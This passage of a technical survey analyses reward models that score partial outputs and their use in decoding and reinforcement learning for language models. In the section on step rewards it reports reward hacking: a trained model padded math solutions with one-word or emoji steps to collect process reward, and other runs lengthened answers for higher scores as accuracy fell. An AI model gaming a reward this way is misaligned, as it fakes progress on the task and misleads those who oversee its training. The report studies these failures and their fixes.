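| Reward model guiding ARGS | Win or tie, Llama 3.2 3B | Win or tie, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| Inherited labels, no filter | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| SP-PRM | 57.0% | 55.3% |

Training on inherited labels without the filter did worse than no prefix training, whereas Rashid and colleagues found the opposite on summaries. The two groups used different reward models and data, and neither result explains the other. SP-PRM did only slightly better than the ordinary reward model.

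On GSM8K, greedy ARGS, which guides token choices with an ordinary reward model, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 54.0 to 45.5 percent. SP-PRM brought it back only to 52.5 percent. The ordinary reward model raised accuracy to 57.5 percent when it chose between larger chunks of text, and to 63.5 percent when it picked the best of 16 complete solutions.

### From a frozen model to a changing one

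A failure in decoding is more informative for reinforcement learning than a success. If prefix scores were exact action values for the frozen model, the sampling version of the rule could not lower the expected reward, because at every prefix it would shift probability toward tokens with higher values. This guarantee doesn't strictly cover greedy ARGS, but on GSM8K the average reward of the finished solutions fell along with their accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the prefix scores being good action values. PPO with λ = 0 would start from the same misleading comparisons between tokens.

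Decoding can tolerate larger errors in the prefix score than training can, partly because it gives the score less weight. If PPO used frozen prefix scores as action values and counted each token's KL penalty only toward that token, training to convergence would produce the sampling version of the ARGS rule with w = 1/β. The ARGS weight of 1.5 corresponds to β = 0.67, while a typical β of 0.05 corresponds to a weight of 20. If the reward model overrates one token by 0.2 relative to another, the error multiplies the odds between them by 1.35 at a weight of 1.5 and by 55 at a weight of 20.

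Real training runs stop well before convergence, and reward models differ in scale, so these weights are only a rough guide. But decoding results get worse when the weight w is too high. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with w and then fell. For PARGS on summaries with k = 10, the average reward fell from 3.88 at a weight of 2 to 2.65 at 2.5.

A frozen score also cannot adjust as the policy learns. Zhou and colleagues point out that their decoder has a fixed target, while the target for PPO's critic changes with the policy.

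This problem occurs in a milder form even when the language model is frozen, because the guided text differs from the text the scorer was trained on. Q♯ therefore collects new training data with the guided model. A second round of this raised validation accuracy by about one point on both sets of math problems.

It is still unclear how quickly scores go out of date, but one result is encouraging. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* applied its predictor to different, larger language models without retraining it, and the method still performed about as well as choosing the best of several complete answers. However, those tests used the scores to choose between blocks of text, and PPO would need them to stay accurate for single tokens.

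## Reinforcement learning experiments: prefix scores as intermediate rewards

A score that guides a frozen model well can still fail as a reward, because training keeps pushing the policy toward outputs whose scores are too high. Several groups have rewarded a policy partway through its answers. Some used the score itself as the reward after each step, which treats a value as if it were a reward, and this has worked badly. Others used the change in the score since the previous step, which resembles an advantage. This has usually worked better, but the reason is harder to identify than it seems.

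### What happens when step scores add up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on competition mathematics. Solutions with a correct final answer earned a success reward. In one run, they also added a process reward model's score for each reasoning step.

The model became less accurate than one trained on the success reward alone, because it had learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it was asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote a few sensible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then many steps that were each a single word or emoji. The total reward was 146.42. Each step could earn at most 1 point, so the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

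The process reward model gave meaningless steps low scores, 0.12 for the word "ready" and 0.20 for an emoji. This counts against Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't recognize such steps as poor. The bigger problem is that any score above zero rewards adding another step.

They tried two repairs. Clipping replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, the sensible steps would earn 0 and the emoji −0.7, so padding would lose reward. The other repair, which they call Delta, pays the difference between neighboring steps' scores. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Both repairs stabilized training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Clipping still pays a level, though, and since an extra step can now only lose reward, it gives the model some reason to write fewer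 steps.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists padding with meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

### RED pays the change in an ordinary reward model's score

*RED* comes closest to a direct trial of this report's question in reinforcement learning, because Li and colleagues used ordinary reward models trained on complete answers and read the output layer at every token. Before the KL penalty, each token earns

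β_c [f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t)] + (1 − β_c) R · 1[a_t ends the output].

The weight β_c sets how much of the reward moves from the end of the answer to the individual tokens. Most runs used β_c = 1, which leaves only the change in the prefix score as the reward.

The main baseline was PPO with the same reward model's score given at the end of each output. The table shows average rewards on test prompts from Nectar, a question-answering dataset, and on Reddit summaries. The last column shows the results of GPT-4's direct comparisons between the two methods' answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

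| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with RED | GPT-4 preferred RED / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.0% / 19.5% |
| Questions, LLaMA3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 41.0% / 29.0% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | not reported |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 51.5% / 43.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 51.5% / 46.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | not reported |

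RED scored higher in all six comparisons, though only barely on the LLaMA summaries. Twenty people also chose RED's outputs more often than PPO's, by 42.0 to 23.5 percent on questions and 46.5 to 36.5 percent on summaries.

### Where could the gain come from?

Li and colleagues proved that RED leaves the advantages unchanged when the state values are exact, so any real gain must come from the ways PPO falls short of an ideal learner.

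The critic is the most likely source. The runs used λ = 0.95, so the terminal reward reaches early tokens almost entirely through the critic, which takes time to learn. With RED, an early token's advantage estimate also includes the changes in the prefix score over roughly the next 20 tokens. If those changes help predict the final score, the policy can start learning before the critic is accurate, but otherwise they bias the update.

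RED also moved the policy further from the reference model. The KL divergence rose sharply early in training, and across methods, models with higher rewards generally had higher divergence. Plain PPO might have reached similar rewards with a weaker KL penalty or more training. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help show how much of RED's advantage came from better credit assignment and how much from moving away from the reference model faster.

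Chance probably accounts for some of the differences too. Leave-one-out training provides a rough check, because RED should have no effect there if each answer gets a single advantage based on its total reward. On Nectar, the test reward for leave-one-out training was 0.25 with RED and −0.08 without it. On the training prompts, the reward was 0.30 with RED and 1.26 without it. Unless the code computed a separate return for each token, these gaps show how much two equivalent runs can differ. The PPO gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points on Nectar are larger than both gaps, but the gain of 0.35 with Qwen2.5 is smaller than the gap on the training prompts.

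In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, with the same spread as the rewards, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat plain PPO, which they take as evidence that the redistribution needn't be accurate. But random noise averages out over many answers, so the test doesn't show the effect of errors that repeat, such as overrating every full stop.

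### Spreading the final score without prefix scores

An earlier method, from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives each token a share of the final score R without scoring any prefixes. The shares are based on the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token feeds into the internal state used to compute the score. The method averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer, so a token with weight w_t receives a reward of w_t R.

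If an answer scores 0.8 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. All the rewards in an answer have the same sign, so a good sentence in a bad answer is penalized, and the penalty grows with the attention the sentence receives.

Chan and colleagues compared this with the usual terminal reward and with spreading the score evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, which depends on the speed of learning as well as the final result.

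| Task | Attention weights | Terminal reward | Even spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

Spreading the reward evenly across tokens gives no information about which tokens mattered, yet on dialogue it produced 86 percent of the attention method's gain. Much of the benefit on dialogue therefore seems to come from putting some reward close to every token. The critic's loss was also much lower with attention-based rewards than with terminal ones, which fits the critic explanation for RED. On movie reviews, however, spreading the reward evenly did worse than the terminal reward at the standard length.

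The attention method did not do well in Li and colleagues' experiments. On Nectar, it scored −0.43 with LLaMA, compared with 1.46 for plain PPO, and 2.48 with LLaMA3, compared with 3.97 for plain PPO.

Chan and colleagues' method also fails a condition of the potential-based shaping theorem, although they argue that it is potential-based shaping. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current prefix. Their potential is R times the total attention weight so far, and R depends on tokens that the policy has not yet written. The rewards still add up to R, so the method does not change which complete answer is best, but it does change the credit that individual tokens receive.

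In the two-token example, suppose the policy has written A and the score is spread evenly over the two tokens. If the second token is 1, the total reward is 1, but half of it goes to A, so the return from the second token onward is only 0.5. If the second token is 2, the return is 0. The gradient for the second token is therefore 0.125 instead of 0.25, even with a perfect critic. In a 100-token answer, the last token would get 1 percent of the credit it should, while its KL penalty would not shrink.

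### Why advantages make safer rewards than values

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that paying each step its advantage keeps the best policy optimal, whichever policy the advantages come from. Paying action values instead can make a worse policy look best. For text, the result about advantages is easy to see. Let μ be any policy. Over a whole answer, its advantages add up to

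R − V^μ(s_0).

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change which answer is best, however good or bad μ's answers are.

Action values lack this protection. Suppose μ begins with A or B equally often but writes 1 after A with probability only 0.1. Then Q^μ(A) = 0.1 and Q^μ(B) = 0.6, and the two kinds of reward give these totals:

| Answer | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
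|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.65 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | −0.35 |
| B1 or B2 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of the action values writes B and earns 0.6, although it could have earned 1. The estimates here are the exact action values of μ, so the failure comes from summing them.

RED's rewards have the same protection because the reward model's prefix scores cancel in the same way, even if those scores are not the values of any policy.

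Jia and colleagues also argue that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their bound depends on how much more likely the new policy is than the data-collecting policy to reach any given state and take a given action there. The ratio of these two probabilities is often far smaller than the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories, because many trajectories can pass through the same state.

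Text is an exception because a prefix has only one possible history. The last prefix and the last token together determine the whole answer, so the two ratios are equal. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times as likely, the ratio for that answer is about 14,000. The result is therefore much less reassuring for token-level training than it first appears.

### Progress as measured by another policy

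Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also reward advantages, but they want them to do more than leave the optimum alone. They treat each reasoning step as an action and weight it by

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

Here π is the policy being trained, μ is a separate policy called the prover, and α is a positive weight. The prover's advantage measures progress, which is how much the step changes the prover's chance of finishing with a correct answer.

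The exact gradient changes direction only if the prover μ differs from the policy π. If μ = π, the added term's expected gradient is α times the original term's, so the total gradient is 1 + α times as large. Changing the learning rate would have the same effect.

This argument leaves out sampling noise. In the two-token example, the terminal reward with a baseline of 0.55 needs about 50 answers to reduce the standard error of the first token's gradient to the size of the gradient. Adding five times the policy's exact advantage makes the gradient six times as large without adding variance, so two answers are enough. The policy's advantage can therefore be very useful if it can be estimated accurately with little computation, and people hope a prefix score will do this.

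A different prover can also encourage exploration. While the policy chooses between 1 and 2 at random, A is worth 0.1 less than B. Under a prover that writes 1 after A with probability 0.9, A is worth 0.3 more than B. The combined difference is −0.1 + 0.3α, which is positive when α is above one third. The policy then becomes more likely to write A, the opening of the best answer, before it has learned to finish that answer.

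The prover should not be too strong. One way to build a prover is to sample K solutions from a policy and keep a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability q after a step, this prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K.

If two steps have success rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the prover's rates with K = 4 are 0.34 and 0.59, so the gap between the steps grows. With K = 32 the rates are 0.966 and 0.999, and the gap almost disappears because the prover succeeds from nearly anywhere. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's action values in place of its advantages, the resulting policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover gives even a useless step a high value, although its advantage for that step is close to zero.

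In their main reinforcement learning runs, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A separate network, trained on sampled continuations from partial solutions, predicted the prover's advantages. Test accuracy rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Both models scored more than 7 points higher than they did when trained on outcomes alone. The smaller model also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster.

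They attribute the gains mainly to exploration, and the trained policies solved problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts. Reduced noise may also have contributed. The best prover for both policy sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, which must have been fairly close to the smaller policy when training began. Such a prover should help little according to the exact-gradient argument, but a lot according to the argument from noise.

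The guarantee that Jia and colleagues proved also doesn't apply to this method, because it weights each step by its own prover advantage and not by those of later steps. If the algorithm added the later advantages too, they would cancel and only rescale the terminal reward, so the exploration effect depends on leaving them out.

However, an outdated prover can push a good policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy has learned always to write 1 after A, so A is worth 0.4 more than B. Under a prover that still chooses at random, A is worth 0.1 less than B. With α = 5, the weight used for the smaller Gemma model, the combined difference is 0.4 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.1, so training pushes the policy toward B. In the actual runs, the provers fell behind the policy within a few updates, but the gains persisted.

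### The Prefix Utility Model

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure progress with a group of small models. The gain from a prefix p on a problem x is

g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅),

where q(x, p) is a small model's success rate when it continues from the prefix and q(x, ∅) is its success rate from scratch. Six models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, each completed every prefix eight times. Zhou and colleagues normalized and averaged the gains, turned them into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem, and trained a Prefix Utility Model (PUM) on these with a Bradley-Terry loss.

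The PUM paper presents gain as an alternative to value because gain corrects for the problem's difficulty. But in reinforcement learning, the reward is the difference in utility between neighboring prefixes, and q(x, ∅) cancels in that difference. For any one small model, the change in gain therefore equals the change in value. This makes PUM's rewards closely similar to Setlur and colleagues' prover advantages, except that PUM uses six weak provers instead of one.

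Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and split each answer into at most eight segments. They compared PUM with a process reward model, where each step's reward was its score minus 0.5, and with a process Q-value model, where the reward was the change in estimated value. They tested each method alone and combined with GRPO's reward for a correct final answer.

| Process signal | What it pays | Accuracy with final-answer reward | Accuracy alone |
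|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 55.2% | not applicable |
| Process reward model | level | 53.6% | 47.9% |
| Process Q-value model | change | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| PUM | change | 58.1% | 57.2% |

The model trained with PUM added to the final-answer reward solved 26 more of the 902 test problems than the model trained with the final-answer reward alone, a modest gain in a single comparison. The differences were much larger when each process signal was used on its own. The model trained with PUM solved 76 more problems than the one trained with the Q-value model and 84 more than the one trained with the process reward model.

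Rewarding changes in score did not keep training with the Q-value model stable. Used alone, both it and the process reward model improved the policy at first, but then the answers grew longer and earned higher process scores while accuracy fell. An algorithm that adds up all later changes is protected because their total is bounded, but here each segment received credit only for its own change. This is the λ = 0 case, in which a scoring error that favors some kinds of text directly affects the update. PUM faced the same risk and remained stable, which suggests that its scores were better, at least over the length of these runs.

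Dense rewards helped most where final answers gave almost no signal. Zhou and colleagues collected about 5,700 problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but PUM can still give higher scores to the failed attempts that made progress. After 20 training steps, the model trained with PUM alone was about 21 points more accurate than the one trained with GRPO. The GRPO model needed about 5.4 times as many steps to get close to the same accuracy.

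## Reinforcement learning experiments: reward models trained to value prefixes

The Prefix Utility Model learned prefix values from sampled continuations, which take a lot of computation to generate. Another approach needs less computation because it uses the data that a reward model needs anyway, either preference pairs or final answers marked right or wrong, and changes the loss so that it also depends on the prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model's loss does not constrain prefix scores, and this change removes that problem. But the scores then reflect how the writers of the training data continue a prefix, and reinforcement learning soon produces a policy that writes differently.

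### Two extra terms in the loss

Nikulkov calls this method Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and adds two penalties. If s_T is the finished answer, they are

lookahead: Σ_t (f(s_t) − f(s_T))²

smoothness: Σ_t (f(s_t) − f(s_{t+1}))².

In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target. It moves f(s_t) toward the target but never moves the target toward f(s_t).

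The lookahead penalty is smallest when a prefix's score equals the expected final score. Suppose the model gives a prefix the score c, and the final score R varies with how the answer continues. The average penalty is

E[(R − c)²] = Var(R) + (E[R] − c)²,

and only the last term depends on c. In the two-token example, the answer after A earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average penalty is 0.25 + (0.5 − c)². It is lowest at c = 0.5, the state value of A.

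The smoothness penalty also moves each partial score toward the expected final score, as working backward from the last token shows. Just before the last token, the best score is the average of the possible final scores. One token earlier, it is the average of those averages, which is again the expected final score. In the example, A and B settle at 0.5 and 0.6, so the prompt settles at 0.55. This result requires fixed targets. If training minimized all the squared differences jointly, the best score for A would lie halfway between the prompt's score and the average of the scores after A.

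Both penalties are standard ways to train a critic. The lookahead penalty is Monte Carlo value learning, which fits each state's value to the return observed at the end. The smoothness penalty is temporal-difference learning, which fits each state's value to the next reward plus γ times the next state's value. Here the target is just the next state's value, because γ = 1 and rewards before the end are zero. A model that minimized these penalties perfectly would return V(s_{t+1}) after each new token, which is that token's action value. The continuation policy would be the one that generated the training data, here the mixture of models behind the Skywork preference pairs.

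Given only the first halves of two answers, TCRM picked the preferred one 88.9 percent of the time with Qwen3 32B and 84.7 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary reward model is near chance on this test. TCRM's accuracy on full answers stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary models'. Smaller models gained less, and Qwen3 1.7B reached only 57.6 percent on half-answers.

The penalty weights need to be chosen carefully, because a model trained too strongly to forecast its own final score becomes less accurate at giving that score. With the lookahead penalty alone, the Llama model kept its accuracy of about 92.6 percent on full answers at a weight of 0.01, but its accuracy fell to 88.3 percent at 0.1 and 72.8 percent at 1.

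### Are the scores really expectations?

Nikulkov tested this directly and found that, early in an answer, TCRM's scores were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, and that the gap narrowed as the answer went on. Exact expectations would show the same pattern, so this is not evidence against the scores. For example, the correct value of A, 0.5, is too low whenever the answer turns out to be A1 and too high whenever it turns out to be A2.

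The correlation between a prefix's score and the remaining error, R − f(s_t), is more informative. If the score were an exact expectation, this correlation would be zero over all answers, since otherwise rescaling the score would improve the forecast. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which means that prefixes with high scores tend to end up higher still, so the scores are too cautious. Nikulkov calculated the correlation separately for preferred and rejected answers. Splitting by outcome would tend to make an exact forecast's correlation negative, so the positive result is fairly strong evidence that the scores are only approximate.

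This kind of caution does limited harm to a policy gradient because it is mostly an error of scale, which the learning rate can correct. A bigger worry is that the score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov's explanation is that an answer can still go wrong until it ends, but this can account for a large jump only if the answer had a real chance of continuing.

### A reward model that is also the critic

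Nikulkov then used TCRM in PPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. TCRM supplied the terminal reward and, in the simplest version, also served as a frozen critic. In another version, Nikulkov trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model, to act as the critic.

| Critic | Peak GPU memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network, ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
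| TCRM with an adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| TCRM, frozen | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

The frozen version cut peak memory by 27 percent and step time by 19 percent. The adapter cut peak memory by the same amount but did not reduce step time, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation.

Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It preferred the adapter version's answer 33.7 percent of the time and the ordinary version's 34.3 percent. The remaining pairs were ties or had verdicts that changed with the order. The difference is not significant (p = 0.85), although a sample of this size could miss a true gap of about five points in either direction. The frozen version, which has the larger savings, was not included in this comparison. A separate reward model gave its answers scores comparable to those of ordinary PPO, and its policy was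 26 percent closer to the starting model in KL divergence.

The TCRM runs used prefix scores only as a baseline, so they don't test the scores as action values. With λ = 1, each token's advantage was R − f(s_t), the return minus the prefix score, and errors in this baseline don't bias the expected gradient. Nikulkov also put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the critic didn't have to predict future penalties.

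At λ = 1, better prefix scores can reduce noise. On the Skywork test answers, the average squared difference between a prefix's score and the final score was 1.22 for the Llama TCRM and 13.62 for the ordinary reward model. The unsquared difference is exactly the advantage at λ = 1, so using the ordinary model as a frozen critic would make the typical squared advantage about eleven times larger. Nikulkov did not run PPO with the ordinary model as the critic, which would have shown how much of the success depends on training the prefix scores.

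TCRM also gives PPO a usable critic from the beginning. A critic that starts from an ordinary reward model's weights needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Pausing the policy for 25 steps while that critic trained did not help, because the policy learned nothing from the data in those steps.

### A value estimate used as the whole advantage

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) comes much closer to using a model's score on a partial output as the action value. Its method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a value model before reinforcement learning, freezes it, and uses its estimate of Q as the advantage. The policy update includes no terminal reward, so nothing corrects the estimate if it is wrong.

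The value model computes Q(τ, s, a), where τ is a sample of question-and-answer pairs from the policy in question. The idea is that these samples reveal how the policy tends to write, so a single model can estimate values for many policies. Training uses answers from several language models, with a score for each finished answer, and minimizes the temporal-difference loss

[r_t + γ Q(τ, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(τ, s_t, a_t)]².

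Huang and colleagues define the advantage inconsistently. Their description of the algorithm uses the estimated Q itself, with no baseline, but their lemma and its proof use Q − b(s), where b(s) is a baseline such as the state value.

Omitting the baseline adds noise. In the two-token example, even the true action values without a baseline gave a noisier gradient than the terminal reward with one. PPO's clipping makes the problem worse, because the amount shared by all the action values cancels only when the average covers all next tokens, and clipping drops some of them once the policy has started to change. A baseline would require no extra estimate here, because the estimated Q of the previous token already estimates V(s_t).

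Despite this, DVPO did better than PPO in every comparison. The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard, PPO | Arena-Hard, DVPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
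| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the base models before reinforcement learning. DVPO's lead on the 8B base model is negligible, but its gains on the instruction-tuned models are substantial. DVPO also reduced memory use by 23 percent and time per step by 32 percent with the 8B base model. With the 3B model, the reductions were 34 and 43 percent. On the 8B model, DVPO reached its best result after about 800 steps, while PPO took 1,250.

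The results are the best evidence so far that a frozen estimate of Q can train a chat model without a terminal reward. But the settings may have favored the frozen estimate. Huang and colleagues list a batch size of 8, probably per GPU, while Nikulkov used 1,024. Noise does more harm relative to bias when batches are small, and PPO's estimates are noisier than the frozen ones.

### Does critic training add information?

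Huang and colleagues defend freezing the value model with an equivalence lemma. The lemma concerns two estimates of the action value, one from a critic trained on a reward model's scores and the other from a value model trained directly on the preference data. Under the assumption that both estimates are close to the true action value Q^π, the two policy gradients are also close, and the difference between them goes to zero as the errors in the estimates do.

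The lemma is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption, because two estimates within ε of the same number are always within 2ε of each other. The difficult question is whether a value model trained only on the preference data can get close to Q^π and stay close as π changes.

In general, a reward model's score on a partial output can't serve as the action value. Even if preference data revealed every terminal reward in the two-token example exactly, the value of A would still be p, the probability that the policy writes 1 next, and no comparison between finished answers determines p. A critic estimates p from new answers that the policy generates. Training a critic therefore adds no information about what people prefer, as Huang and colleagues argue, but it does add information about what the policy will do.

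Huang and colleagues' claim that rewards are "largely policy-invariant" is true of finished answers but not of the values of partial ones. They account for this in DVPO by giving the value model samples from the policy, although elsewhere they describe the model as "policy-agnostic".

It is unclear how much the samples help, because Huang and colleagues report no comparison with a value model that lacks them. Answers to unrelated questions may show that a policy is good at arithmetic or tends to ramble, but they are unlikely to show how often it writes 1 after A. Huang and colleagues also allow a training sample to be the same answer whose prefix the model is scoring. The input then includes the ending, so the model can learn to look up the outcome instead of predicting it, as Manvi and colleagues' leaky critic did.

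Their direct test of the value model is inconclusive. On held-out UltraFeedback answers, the value model gave the better answer a higher average value 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for PPO's critic. But the answers came from other language models, while PPO's critic had learned the values of its own policy's text. The test measures how well each model ranks other models' answers, which is closer to what a reward model does.

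### Log-ratios as token advantages

A language model can also score tokens without an added output layer, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next token. *From r to Q* shows how to interpret these probabilities after direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit reward, which is the sum over tokens of the log-ratio β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

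To see what each log-ratio means, start with the best policy under a KL penalty, π\*. It satisfies

π\*(a_t | s_t) = π_ref(a_t | s_t) exp((V_soft(s_{t+1}) − V_soft(s_t)) / β),

where V_soft is the KL-regularized soft value, equal to R on a finished answer. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π\*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = V_soft(s_{t+1}) − V_soft(s_t).

The right-hand side is the change in soft value caused by the token, which is the token's advantage under the best regularized policy. If DPO finds that policy, its log-ratios are exactly these advantages.

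The log-ratios are still not the advantages that PPO needs. In the two-token example with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the log-ratio is +0.010 for A, +0.380 for 1 after A, and −0.620 for 2 after A. But the advantage of A under the uniform policy is −0.05. The signs for A differ because the best regularized policy writes 1 after A 73 percent of the time, while the uniform policy does so half the time.

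*From r to Q* illustrates token credit with two summaries of a Reddit post about a job offer. One correctly describes a $38,000 offer for an entry-level position, and the other changes it to $250,000 for a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed clearly at the altered words and barely at the others. This is encouraging, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the model assigns credit correctly.

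Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extended the idea to other losses, including one that needs only right-or-wrong labels on whole answers. They call the result an implicit process reward model. Their central proposition states that the log-ratios added up to any prefix s equal

β log E[exp(r(y) / β)],

where r(y) is the reward implied by the model's own log-ratios on the finished answer y, and the reference model writes the rest of the answer. They conclude that training on whole answers gives a Q function for free.

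But this identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, that assign positive probability to the same texts, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. It guarantees that a prefix's score is consistent with the rewards the model implies for every way of completing it. Those implied rewards may still be wrong, and the training data include only a few of the possible completions.

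### Why whole answers leave the split open

Training on whole answers constrains only the sum of an answer's log-ratios, and a small case shows how far the token credits can vary. Suppose the only training comparison prefers A1 to B2, β = 1, and the reference model is uniform. Consider two possible trained models:

| | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of 1 after A | Log-ratio of B | Log-ratio of 2 after B |
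|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that credits the first token | +0.470 | 0 | −0.916 | 0 |
| Model that credits the second token | 0 | +0.470 | 0 | −0.916 |

One model writes A with probability 0.8 and then chooses 1 or 2 at random. The other chooses its first token at random, then writes 1 with probability 0.8 after either token. Both give A1 a total of +0.470 and B2 a total of −0.916, so the loss can't distinguish them, even though one model puts all the credit on the first token and the other puts it all on the second. Only comparisons involving A2 or B1 would distinguish them.

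Neural networks generalize, so the split across tokens is not arbitrary in practice. Nikulkov also trained DPO-style log-ratio models on the Skywork pairs. Summing their log-ratios up to the midpoint of each answer identified the better answer 74 to 80 percent of the time, far more often than ordinary reward models did at the same point. A plausible reason is that each token's log-ratio is a term in the training loss, while an ordinary reward model's midpoint score is not. On complete answers, however, the log-ratio models were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than ordinary reward models of the same size.

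### Training every prefix on the outcome

Gao and colleagues, in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep the log-ratios but train them at every prefix. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) scores the text after t tokens by the average log-ratio so far,

v_t = (β / t) Σ_{i≤t} log(π_φ(a_i | s_i) / π_ref(a_i | s_i)),

where π_φ is the reward model. If the final answer is correct, the loss pushes v_t above a margin at every t, and if it is wrong, the loss pushes v_t below the negative of that margin. This labels some good steps as bad and some bad steps as good. As with Monte Carlo value learning, the labels record only whether this particular continuation succeeded, and the model has to average over many answers. Because of the margin, the result is a score that separates likely successes from likely failures, and not a calibrated probability.

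ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. With Qwen3 0.6B, IPVRM scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for log-ratios trained with DPO and 25.4 for the implicit process reward model of Yuan and colleagues. With Qwen3 8B, the lead was smaller, with scores of 45.6, 42.4 and 42.2 respectively.

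TCRM also scored only slightly higher than log-ratio models of its size. On Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov's version scored 44.9 after training on mathematical solutions, against 43.2 for an implicit process reward model. The same method trained on general preference pairs scored 23.7, so training on every prefix doesn't make up for data from the wrong domain. The best model trained on labels for individual steps, which was also much larger, scored 78.3.

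Gao and colleagues combined GRPO's reward for a correct final answer with token advantages from a reward model. They also tested DistRL, which adds updates for tokens that the policy didn't sample. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training signal | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward only | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
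| With DPO-trained log-ratios | 14.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| With IPVRM | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| With IPVRM and DistRL | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

IPVRM improved both Qwen models by about two to three points but made little difference to the Llama models. The DPO-trained log-ratios lowered accuracy on two of the four models, so adding dense token credit can make a model less accurate.

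A log-ratio model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so DistRL can cheaply compare several next tokens. It gives every token that had a probability of at least 0.1 under the old policy the advantage

β log(π_φ(a | s_t) / π_old(a | s_t)).

This nudges the policy toward tokens that the reward model favors more than the old policy did. The extra gain was modest, between 0.1 and 1.4 points. On average, only 1.33 tokens passed the threshold at each position, so there were usually few tokens to compare.

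### What the differences measure

Gao and colleagues warn that their token advantages are neither differences in the probability of success nor unbiased estimates of the return. The algebra shows one reason. IPVRM trains the average log-ratio v_t, but the policy update uses the change in the total, which is

t v_t − (t − 1) v_{t−1} = v_{t−1} + t (v_t − v_{t−1}).

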